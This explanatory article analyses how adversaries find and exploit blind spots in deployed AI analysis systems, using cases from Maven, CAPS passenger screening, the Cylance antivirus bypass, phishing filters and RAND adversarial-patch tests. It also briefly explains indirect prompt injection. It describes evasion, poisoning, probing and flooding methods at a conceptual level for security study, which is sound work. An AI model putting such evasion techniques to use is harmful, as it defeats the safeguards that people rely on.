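# How adversaries exploit known blind spots in deployed AI analysis systems

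## What a blind spot is and what an adversary needs to exploit it

An AI analysis system is software that uses machine learning to classify, rank, flag or summarise evidence for someone who then acts on it. It may identify vehicles in satellite images, score travellers for extra screening or summarise a long court filing. The trained model works alongside sensors, databases, screens and staff, so *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) treats an AI system as an information system with AI models among its components. A model's mistake causes harm only when someone later in the process relies on it.

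A detection system can miss a vehicle that is there (a missed target, or false negative) or flag a rock as a vehicle (a false alarm, or false positive). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, because a detection model typically produces a score and its operators choose the score at which it raises a flag. If they lower that threshold, the system detects more vehicles but also flags more rocks.

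A blind spot is a recognisable kind of input on which a system errs far more often than its average error rate suggests. Every imperfect system makes errors, but if they fall without any pattern, nobody can tell in advance where the next one will come. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give a formal version. Take an image classifier f and a set D of labelled images. A blind spot is a subset Ψ of D that a single human concept unites, and on which f performs far worse than on the remaining images:

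p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ)

Here p is some measure of performance, such as the share of real targets that f finds. In one of their examples, models that diagnose skin cancer sometimes rely on the ink some dermatologists use to mark lesions, so they perform differently on marked and unmarked skin.

The concept that defines a blind spot has to come from what the images show. Suppose f is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. Someone who collects only the failures will measure 0% accuracy and might conclude that f cannot handle such pictures at all. Plumb and colleagues warn against this mistake, which would mislead an attacker as easily as a developer.

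*ESCAPE* (2023) notes that other researchers call blind spots systematic errors or "unknown-unknowns". *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked people to describe such groups of images in words, because developers can discuss and act on a weakness they can describe. An adversary can act on the same description, for example by turning "it misses vehicles under snow" into an order to a driver.

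### Where governments use these systems

The heaviest documented use of AI analysis systems is military. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes "decision support systems" that take in all kinds of data, turn it into information for particular users and automate some of the steps in carrying out a decision. It mentions Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. Its main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In 2022, a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

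Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that in November the Coast Guard was pursuing the system too. These figures come from officials who favour the system, and they measure use rather than accuracy.

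Consolidating analysis systems could let one weakness reach further. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This can produce a monoculture, in which many users rely on the same model or on models that share the same errors. It doesn't have to, because one system can combine different kinds of sensors. Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it (GZERO Media, 2026), and radar may catch a vehicle that a camera model misses.

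Civilian offices mostly use general assistants built on large language models. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of American states and territories, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. This figure doesn't measure what share of staff use the tools. Typical tasks include summarising documents and answering emails. Reading court filings is a special case of this work, because a party with a stake in the outcome writes the text that the model reads.

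### Why average accuracy does not measure security

Developers usually report accuracy as an average over a test set that resembles ordinary use, which can hide large differences between conditions. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, describes tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and did worse away from the deserts that dominated its training data. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, cites the book's figures for models whose success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A test set with equal numbers of images from the two countries would give an average of 50%, which matches the success rate in neither. These models are old, so the numbers shouldn't be taken as Maven's performance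 in 2026.

No adversary arranged the jungle. But one who can choose where to walk can choose the jungle, and this breaks the link between average accuracy and security. Let p(x) be the probability that the system misses a target when it receives input x, and let q(x) be the share of ordinary inputs that look like x. Then:

average miss rate = Σ q(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x

adversary's best chance = max p(x), taken over the inputs x in F

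F is the feasible set: the inputs that still serve the adversary's purpose and that it can afford. A smuggler could avoid detection by a border camera by not sending the lorry, but the goods would not move, so that option is not in F. A disguise that costs more than the cargo is not in F either. The second line does not include the frequency q(x). A weakness on very rare inputs therefore barely changes the average, but it is as useful as a weakness on common inputs to an adversary who can produce the rare ones on purpose.

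Suppose a system examines 10,000 images, each containing a vehicle, and misses 100 of the vehicles, so its accuracy is 99%. Suppose also that 80 of the misses fall in one recognisable group of 200 images, such as vehicles partly covered by snow. An adversary who picks a situation at random escapes detection 1% of the time, while one who knows about the group and can get into it escapes 40% of the time. The system misses only 20 of the other 9,800 vehicles, about 0.2%, so in summer, when an adversary can't use snow, it is safer than its average accuracy suggests.

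If the developer halves the errors outside the group, accuracy rises to 99.1%, but the informed adversary still escapes 40% of the time. A system that missed 300 images with no pattern to them would be only 97% accurate, yet an adversary who knew about its errors would escape just 3% of the time. A buyer who expects informed adversaries may be better off with the less accurate system.

An adversary could also escape more than 40% of the time. Someone who could test each image beforehand would pick one of the 80 known misses and escape nearly every time, provided the real scene matched the tested one, which changes in light and camera angle often prevent. An adversary's success therefore depends on what it knows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish white-box attacks,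 which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none. They concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defend it as a way to test a system against "worst-case adversaries". White-box results are therefore best read as a warning about what is possible, since they are a poor guide to what a typical adversary will achieve.

A model can be accurate on most inputs and still fail on almost every input of a particular kind. Plumb and colleagues built models with this flaw on purpose. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes, trained models to tell whether a square was present, and gave wrong labels to the training images in chosen groups, such as every picture with both a square and a circle. The trained models were right on about 99% of images outside those groups and on almost none inside them. Because the flaw was deliberate, the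 experiment doesn't show how often one like it arises by accident.

### The four steps of exploitation

To exploit a blind spot, an adversary must learn of it, craft an input or tactic that falls within it, deliver that input or tactic to the system, and benefit before anyone notices.

An adversary may learn about a blind spot through technical methods, such as sending harmless probes or practising on a substitute model, or just by remembering which lorries got through. Exploiting it can also be technical, as when someone computes a pattern to paint on a roof, but a simple tactic is often enough. For example, an adversary who has noticed that snow helps can wait for it without knowing anything about machine learning.

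How easily an adversary can deliver the input depends on who controls what the system receives. People who own the vehicle or write the document already control much of it. Feeding a false signal into a military sensor is much harder, and the adversary may also have to get past other sensors that do not share the weakness.

Finally, the adversary must act before the blind spot is fixed. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models American forces were using had not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite imagery, had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, and trained them on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. Russian forces would have had to discover the weakness and act on it before this work was finished. The Americans knew that their models were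 doing badly, but a miss leaves no trace by itself, and a developer who never learns of it has nothing to retrain on.

Faster analysis gives an adversary more time to exploit a blind spot, because staff have less chance to check the output and notice the error. GZERO Media reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. It also reports Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is eroding. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, raises the same worry about recommendations that staff must verify under time pressure.

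An adversary must complete all four steps, so their probabilities multiply. If it had a 70% chance at each step, independently of the others, it would complete all four about 24% of the time. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities, and much of the disagreement about the danger is over what they are.

### Hiding and flooding

An adversary who wants to hide can take advantage of a system's tendency to miss targets. In the use case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch, the system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, so a target may escape notice just by ranking below the point where busy analysts stop reading.

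In flooding, the adversary exploits false alarms by putting out decoys that the system will flag, so that reviewers lose the real targets among them. Suppose reviewers can check 100 detections a day and normally get 20, all of them real. If 400 decoys also raise flags, checking 100 of the 420 detections at random will find only about five of the real ones, even though the model flagged all 20. Flooding is an integrity violation in the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, because the model produces the outputs the adversary wants, but for the overworked reviewers it comes close to a loss of service.

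In a US Army exercise in late 2020, troops used an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in satellite imagery, as Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported. The inflatable was a reasonable stand-in for a real tank in an exercise, but in a war the same detection would be a false alarm and might waste a missile.

Enough false alarms can also drive people away from a system. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson recalled that early Maven models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and, once, a cloud for a school bus. Operators stopped using the models, even though no enemy had tried to cause the errors.

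### Evasion, data poisoning and prompt injection

Attacks on these systems also differ in what the adversary touches. In evasion, it shapes an input so that a finished system misjudges it, and leaves the system itself alone. Camouflage that defeats a vehicle detector is evasion, and so is a well-timed drive through the snow. (Vassilev and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for modified inputs that stay similar to the original.)

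Data poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The adversary tries to create a blind spot, rather than find an existing one, by planting material in the training data so that the system learns something false or harmful. The mislabelled squares and circles are a small example of this, although Plumb and colleagues controlled every label and a real poisoner would usually control only a small part of the data.

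In a prompt injection attack, an adversary places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. This works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to a Center for Internet Security report summarised by Help Net Security. The attacker may type the text into the system directly or hide it in a web page, email or document that the system later retrieves. The indirect form is the greater concern for analysis systems because they are built to read other people's documents. It also fits the definition of a blind spot fairly well, because documents that contain instructions are a recognisable kind of input on which a summariser may fail far more often than its average failure rate suggests.

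People disagree about how much danger this creates. One view is that adversaries will find and use the known weaknesses of any system worth deceiving, because they can choose the cases it handles worst and need only one that works. Sceptics reply that such attacks are rarely worthwhile, since all four steps have to succeed and there is often an easier way to deceive the same people. Others prefer not to rely on either view. They assume that someone will eventually fool the system, so they try to limit the damage, for example by restricting what the system can access and requiring human approval before it takes sensitive actions, as the Center for Internet Security advises.

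## The case that known weaknesses will be found and used

A deployed AI analysis system often stays the same for months, responds to everyone it analyzes, and makes errors that follow a pattern. People who expect adversaries to exploit these systems argue that these conditions are enough. A patient adversary can try one input after another, see how the system responds to each, and gradually map its errors, even if the design stays secret.

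In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) traces the pattern in the errors to how models learn. A model that recognises stop signs has learned patterns of colour and shape from many example pictures and knows nothing else about signs. Those patterns work well on pictures like the ones in the training set, but a few pieces of tape on a sign can disrupt them. Comiter argues that adversaries have a built-in advantage because they can invent endless variations, while the training set is finite. He adds that developers can't patch the weakness like an ordinary bug, because it isn't a programming mistake.

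The point about endless variations is weaker than it seems, because most of them may not fool the model. The adversary still has to find one that does and that it has the means to use.

Comiter thinks that secrecy makes the search for weaknesses harder without preventing it. An adversary with a copy of the model can compute a misleading input by standard methods. One with only the training data can train a proxy model and prepare the attack on that. One with neither can study the target's outputs, or if it can't see those, use trial and error. For example, someone might keep uploading altered versions of a banned picture until a content filter lets one through. Comiter presents trial and error as the case in which the adversary has no access at all, but the uploader does see whether the picture stays up. An online filter gives that feedback to anyone, whereas a system that analyses satellite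 images gives none to the driver of a lorry in the picture, who may learn the result only if a missile is fired at it.

Knowledge of the training data can make up for some of the missing feedback. Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said in Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* in 2018, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." Good labelled data is so scarce that many developers share the same datasets, which makes it easier for an adversary to know what a system was trained on. An adversary who learned that a model had trained mostly on desert scenes would know to try the jungle first. At the same conference, Deborah Frincke, the research director of the National Security Agency, told her audience to expect a smart adversary with its own AI to be scrutinising American systems.

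Jennifer Ewbank, who led digital transformation at the CIA, wrote in The Cipher Brief in 2025 that adversaries will certainly target these systems. She argues that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to protect against all of them. Her military example, a pattern on vehicles that makes a drone mistake them for civilian infrastructure, is hypothetical, though former officials may know of real cases they can't publish.

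### Probing an airport screening system

The most explicit version of the argument, which predates all of these, is in *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper written for an MIT course and later published in *First Monday*. The paper analysed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration had deployed in 1999. CAPS compared each passenger's ticket-buying history with a secret profile and computed a threat index. On each flight, it flagged the 3% to 8% of passengers with the highest scores, along with a few others chosen at random. The government kept the details secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss inferred how the system worked from news reports, leaks and interviews with airport staff. They guessed that a small neural network did the scoring.

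After September 2001, passengers whom CAPS flagged could usually tell, because a flag could mean a body search, questions or a separate queue. Chakrabarti and Strauss saw that a terrorist cell could send members on ordinary flights, unarmed, to find out which of them the system ignored. CAPS might flag most of the cell, but the cell needs only one unflagged member.

They then asked how much the cell would gain. Suppose that an airport can search 8% of passengers closely, and that a close search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time while the ordinary check catches 25%. Under random selection, all of the 8% are random. Under CAPS, 2% are random and the profile picks the other 6%. Let c be the chance that the profile flags the operative on the day of the attack. Then:

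CAPS: Pr(arrest) = 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.75c + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 0.26 + 0.5c

Random selection: Pr(arrest) = 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.29

The two are equal when c is 6%. If the profile flags half of all terrorists, CAPS catches 51% of them and is much better than random selection. If the cell has found someone whom the profile never flags, CAPS catches 26%, which is three percentage points worse. (The paper gives the gap as four points, which is a slip.)

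A few probes could be enough to bring c down. Suppose the system flags four-fifths of a cell's recruits, those who fit the profile, on 90% of their flights, and the rest on 2%. A recruit picked at random then has a 72% chance of being flagged. After one flight without a flag, the chance on the next flight is about 28%, because most recruits who fit the profile would have been flagged on the first. After two such flights it is about 5.5%, already below the break-even point. This works only because the system treats the same person in much the same way each time.

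Chakrabarti and Strauss tested the idea with a simulation, since nobody outside the government knew the real scores. They assumed that terrorists' scores and ordinary passengers' scores each followed a bell curve. For each of several versions of this assumption and each number of probes, they simulated 7,000 attacks, with 75 randomly generated passengers on every probing flight. CAPS did worse than random selection once the cell required about four unflagged probes before an attack, and the profile no longer helped at all once it required six.

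### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Chakrabarti and Strauss say openly that their detection rates of 75% and 25% are arbitrary. The break-even point doesn't depend on them, though. Let h be the detection rate of the close search and l that of the ordinary check. In either system:

Pr(arrest) = l + (h − l) × (chance of a close search)

The chance of a close search is 2% + c under CAPS and 8% under random selection. CAPS therefore does worse whenever c is below 6%, as long as a close search detects more than an ordinary one. The size of the gap depends on the detection rates of the close search (h) and the ordinary search (l), and it can't exceed 0.06 × (h − l). That limit is three percentage points with the paper's numbers, 0.6 points if the close search is only ten points better, and six points if the close search catches everything and the ordinary one catches nothing.

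The quality of the ordinary check matters far more. If it caught 40% of terrorists instead of 25%, random selection would catch 42.8%, and CAPS would catch 40.7% even if the cell had beaten it completely. The 40% is as arbitrary as the other figures, but Chakrabarti and Strauss sensibly conclude that money spent on searches everyone goes through would do more good.

The guessed scores are a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges. Chakrabarti and Strauss found that changing the bell curves made little difference to the number of probes, but it greatly changes the number of recruits a cell needs. In their most accurate profile, terrorists average 70 out of 100 and ordinary passengers 20, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. Only about 17% of terrorists would then score below the top 6% of ordinary passengers, so a cell would have to try about six recruits to find one who did.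 With their weaker profile, where the averages are 50 and 30, about 71% would score low enough, so the first or second recruit would usually be suitable.

If scores follow a bell curve, somebody in a large enough group will score low. But a real cell can choose only from the recruits it can find, and if they all scored high, the cell would only learn from probing that it had nobody to send. Chakrabarti and Strauss reply that terrorists are diverse, citing John Walker Lindh, Richard Reid, Ted Kaczynski and Timothy McVeigh, but a single cell probably could not have recruited all four.

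They also assume that the profile stays the same between the probes and the attack, because the Justice Department certified it only periodically. Suppose instead that the cell has brought c down to zero, but the operators reshuffle the profile before the attack with probability s, and the new profile has a 50% chance of flagging the operative. Then c is 0.5s, and CAPS beats random selection again once s exceeds 12%. So the result is quite sensitive to changes in the system, but only to those that alter who gets flagged. A model retrained on much the same data would probably flag much the same people.

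Finally, they assume that probing costs no more than a plane ticket and goes unnoticed. If each probe carried a 1% chance of exposing the cell, six probes followed by an attack would end in capture about 30% of the time, even with c at zero. Under random selection the cell would have no reason to probe and would face a 29% chance of capture. Probes by recruits who failed would add to the risk. Chakrabarti and Strauss note that probing works only where a failed probe is harmless. Nobody can find out whether an X-ray machine misses a bomb without carrying one through. For the same reason they advise hiding the flags, for instance by giving suspect luggage a slower scan out of the passenger's sight.

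As evidence that terrorists already knew to choose attackers by seeing who gets flagged, the paper cites a Newsweek report that Mohammed Atta and the other September 11 hijackers practised on the flights they later seized. But rehearsing an attack is different from using test flights to choose who will carry it out. By the paper's count, CAPS failed to flag the luggage of ten of the nineteen hijackers, so it flagged about half of them, far more than 6%. A flag affected only checked luggage at the time, so the hijackers had little reason to avoid one and perhaps no way of noticing it.

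Chakrabarti and Strauss overstate their case when they claim that any system of this kind is "bound to be" less secure than random selection. They do show that an organised group with varied members can do better against a profile than against chance, if its members can see their flags, the profile rarely changes and probing loses them almost nothing. Attackers who don't probe are still more likely to be caught under the profile. If CAPS flags half of them, it would catch fewer attackers overall than random selection only if more than 88% of all attackers had used probing to get their c down to zero. A government might reasonably worry more about the organised minority anyway, because they are the most able to carry out a large attack.

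### A learned bias in an antivirus product

Outsiders have also quickly found and exploited a blind spot in a commercial system. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber described how they got known malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network.

Cylance's antivirus model had learned to treat features typical of a particular legitimate program as very strong evidence that a file was harmless. When those features appeared in a malicious file, they outweighed everything else. The researchers could add harmless material with those features and leave the malicious code unchanged. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that they compared this to a face recognition system that classifies a person wearing a false beak as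 a bird.

The bias may have started as a remedy for false alarms. Cylance had exempted some legitimate programs from detection. Skylight Cyber suspects that it did so because the model kept flagging them, and that later training built the preference into the model. If so, Cylance reduced false alarms but caused the model to miss some malware. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, conceded to Vice that the model might have overestimated how good the "good" files were.

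Researchers got all ten programs on a list of the most common malware past Cylance's antivirus product by adding the same material to each file. The method also worked on about 84% of a further 384 malicious files, and on 88.5% (340 files) when they added more of the material. In Cylance's own tests, the success rate was 50%, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The centre, which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

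SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that Ashkenazy said the whole project, including the write-up, took about a week. By Permeh's account, Cylance retrained its models only about every six months. An attacker who worked as fast as Skylight Cyber and kept quiet could therefore have used the weakness for months, unless Cylance noticed it some other way. Cylance had advertised that its AI could predict attacks weeks, months or even years ahead.

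The researchers had great advantages, however. They bought a copy of the product, took it apart, and could read the score it gave each file. That is close to a white-box attack, so it is weak evidence of how someone would fare against a government system they can't buy. They also chose an easy target. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they had tried to get a product from CrowdStrike, a competitor, and found it harder to obtain. He thought that products from Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on machine learning for the method to matter.

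BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. It had a fix three days after Skylight Cyber published the method. BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called it completely irresponsible that Skylight Cyber had not warned the company beforehand. A criminal would not have warned the company either, or published the method afterwards.

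The effect of the fix is less clear. Ashkenazy had predicted that the company could quickly block the trick but would need much longer to remove the underlying bias. In September 2019 SE Labs, an outside laboratory, tested the updated product at BlackBerry's request. It modified samples of common malware using Skylight Cyber's techniques and some others, and the product caught every one, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). Skylight Cyber said it could not check the business edition, but reported the same month that the trick still worked on the home edition.

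The CERT Coordination Center thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this judgment on similar networks that researchers had fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars, but admitted that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of computer files makes tampering harder. The case is therefore good evidence that a determined outsider can find a blind spot in a product they can buy, but weaker evidence that another will always remain after the repair.

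### Exploiting the need for familiar data

An adversary doesn't have to prepare an input for any particular model. An essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, argues that Australia can't compete with China or the United States in military AI and should concentrate on making its adversaries' AI useless. It proposes two ways to do this without new technology.

A "Data Desert" is an area, physical or digital, in which an enemy's AI finds little it can use. Australian forces would create one by jamming sensors, sending false signals and keeping radio silence. They would also remove military doctrine and other traces of themselves from the internet. "Inverse Logic" means behaving in ways an enemy's models would not predict, with false fleet movements, decoys that fit no category and drones that fly like flocks of birds. The essayist hopes that the enemy would waste computing power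 on these puzzles, lose confidence in its systems and rely on people again.

Both ideas depend on the weakness Comiter describes, which is that a model trained on one kind of data can fail on another. They also avoid some of the difficulties a cell probing CAPS would face. A navy can guess fairly well what an enemy's model has learned about it without seeing the model, because much of the training data records the navy's own habits. It can then break those habits when it matters most. Commanders did similar things long before machine learning. In 1999, Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys to fool NATO's infrared sensors, according to Breaking Defense.

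The essay cites no trial of either proposal, and both may work less well than its author hopes. A patch of sea that suddenly goes silent may show an enemy where to look. Many systems are built to detect unusual behaviour, so a strange fleet movement could attract attention instead of causing confusion. If a navy behaves oddly often enough, that behaviour becomes training data too. And although the essayist calls the strategy cheap, false fleet movements use up ships, fuel and crews, and radio silence hampers the side that keeps it. These drawbacks matter to the wider dispute because sceptics, including researchers at the American policy institute RAND, doubt that attacks on AI are usually worth the effort.

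The essayist admits that the strategy has dangers. Allies might come to distrust a country that deliberately hides and distorts information. An enemy's AI might also respond to confusing inputs with aggressive, high-risk behaviour, so successfully confusing it could leave Australia in a worse conflict.

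## The case that such attacks rarely pay in practice

Sceptics accept that adversaries will try to deceive AI analysis systems but doubt that many will use computed attacks, in which software works out a misleading input from the mathematics of the model. Such attacks usually require knowledge of the model and close control over its inputs. An adversary who lacks either can often get the same result with a much cruder method.

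Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made an early version of this argument. They looked at more than fifty papers on defending models and found that nearly all assumed the same contest. The attacker receives an ordinary input x, whose correct label is y, and may add a change δ to it as long as the change stays below some limit ε. The attacker then looks for the most harmful change:

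maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The model's loss, L, measures how wrong its answer is. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient of L, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases L.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with a change nobody would notice, and found no compelling example. A person who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with odd cropping. Someone who has to pass both a face recognition camera and a guard would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

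The best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers designed stickers that make a self-driving car misread one, but designing them takes effort and expertise, and they may fail on a different model. Knocking the sign over takes neither, and it works from every angle and in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down.

None of this should reassure a system's owner, because dropping the limit on δ gives the adversary more inputs to choose from, which can only raise its best chance of success. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them.

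### What attackers do to phishing and spam filters

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. The idea came from a July 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from a computed attack.

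*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* uses data from a security company's working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which were left for human experts to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers studied a small number of the others. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which used tricks that had been around for decades.

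Two teams that relied only on what they knew about phishing also did well in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. One won with 320 queries, and the other came third with 608. But the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries may be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's labour.

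The third case, Facebook's spam filter, is partial evidence against the argument that a patient outsider can map any system. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, including the repeated queries an outsider would use to map it. Later layers combine machine learning with other techniques, and the final decision comes after a delay. A spammer has to get past every layer and may not learn which one stopped the message.

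The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 9,000 pages are those the detector was unable to classify confidently, so they exclude any page it misclassified with high confidence. An incident database has a similar gap, because it lists only attacks that somebody has noticed and traced to a cause. Near the end of their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence is limited. They asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

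Later work on network intrusion detection repeats the claim. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and his co-authors for the lack of known cases, so the three papers shouldn't count as three separate findings. The 2026 paper adds that such attacks would be hard because outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, and because the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't alter them freely.

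An attacker who computes no gradients may still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an adversary could run much the same search by making random changes and keeping the best, which would take more tries but require no copy of the model. A driver who waits for snow exploits a blind spot without computing anything. The sceptics' evidence is therefore much more about how adversaries exploit blind spots than about whether they do.

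### How much inside knowledge is worth

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, gives the fullest military version of the argument. In its scenario, American forces are searching for a valuable enemy asset. They collect more camera images, radar images and intercepted communications than people could examine. AI systems screen all three, another program combines the detections, and people review whatever the system flags. The enemy wants to keep the system from flagging the asset.

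Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that alter data inside the American network, since an enemy with that access could do more destructive things. The enemy in their scenario instead has to change something physical, such as a vehicle's paint or a radio's signal.

Their first experiment measured how much the enemy gains from knowing the model. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, and trained a small neural network that classified 73% of them correctly. They then attacked it with a one-step version of the gradient method:

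x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and taking its sign moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε. If attackers did not have the model, they trained a proxy and computed the changes on that.

| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
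| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time. The attacker who knew nothing lowered the model's accuracy most of the way to that level, achieving 85% of the drop that full knowledge allowed. Zhang and colleagues say that 18% accuracy is low enough to disrupt operations. These results fit poorly with one of their main findings, that high knowledge requirements make such attacks hard to carry out.

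The experiment favored the attacker, though. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that the attacker's proxy model ended up very similar to the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%, but a real enemy's data would probably differ by more than blur. The attacker in the experiment could also alter every pixel directly, which the scenario doesn't allow. So the case against these attacks must depend mainly on how hard they are to deliver.

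Neither of the two defences tried on the same model looks attractive. In one, the defender splits the training data among three models and keeps two in reserve in case an attacker steals the first. Each model was weaker because it had less data, and accuracy under the no-knowledge attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything. The other defence shuffles the pixels in a way the attacker can't easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%.

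### Printed patches on a Jeep

To test delivery, the RAND team used adversarial patches, printed patterns computed to disrupt a detection model. The researchers fixed patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route, then drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had computed the patches with complete knowledge of the three detection models they were trying to fool.

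When the researchers pasted patches into images digitally, all three models' detection rates fell to nearly zero. Outdoors, a patch could still cause errors from a low height, such as making a model detect the Jeep as two objects. The effect disappeared above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The models also weren't ideal for the test, since none had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building.

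The size of patch an enemy needs to fool a surveillance aircraft depends on how much ground each pixel of the camera covers. Zhang and colleagues infer that patches would have to be at least the size of football fields, which would rule out hiding anything that moves. Their arithmetic works if the camera stays the same, since a one-metre patch that just works at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide to look the same at 25,000 feet. But a surveillance aircraft can carry a longer lens, which magnifies the patch along with the Jeep, so the football field is a poor guide to what an enemy would need against a high-resolution camera.

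Zhang and colleagues' other point about scale is better. The enemy doesn't choose the angle or magnification of the picture, and a patch tends to work only over a narrow range of sizes. They suggest running each image through models built for several scales, since a patch is unlikely to fool them all, but they did not test this.

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an excellent adversarial patch would fail on video. If the patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the model still detects the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They think a clever program could track the vehicle from those detections. They note that the estimate assumes uncorrelated errors.

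Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the errors will be correlated. If the patch instead works or fails for ten seconds at a time, depending on the light and the angle, and still works 99% of the time, the average wait for a detection is about 17 minutes. The vehicle's chance of crossing a one-minute gap undetected is then 94%, compared with about one in 70 million if the frames were independent. Once the patch did fail, the model would get ten seconds of clear detections and the vehicle would be easier to track, but by then it might have reached cover. The estimate is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, but RAND's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the patches in the field worked far less than 99% of the time.

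### Newer field tests

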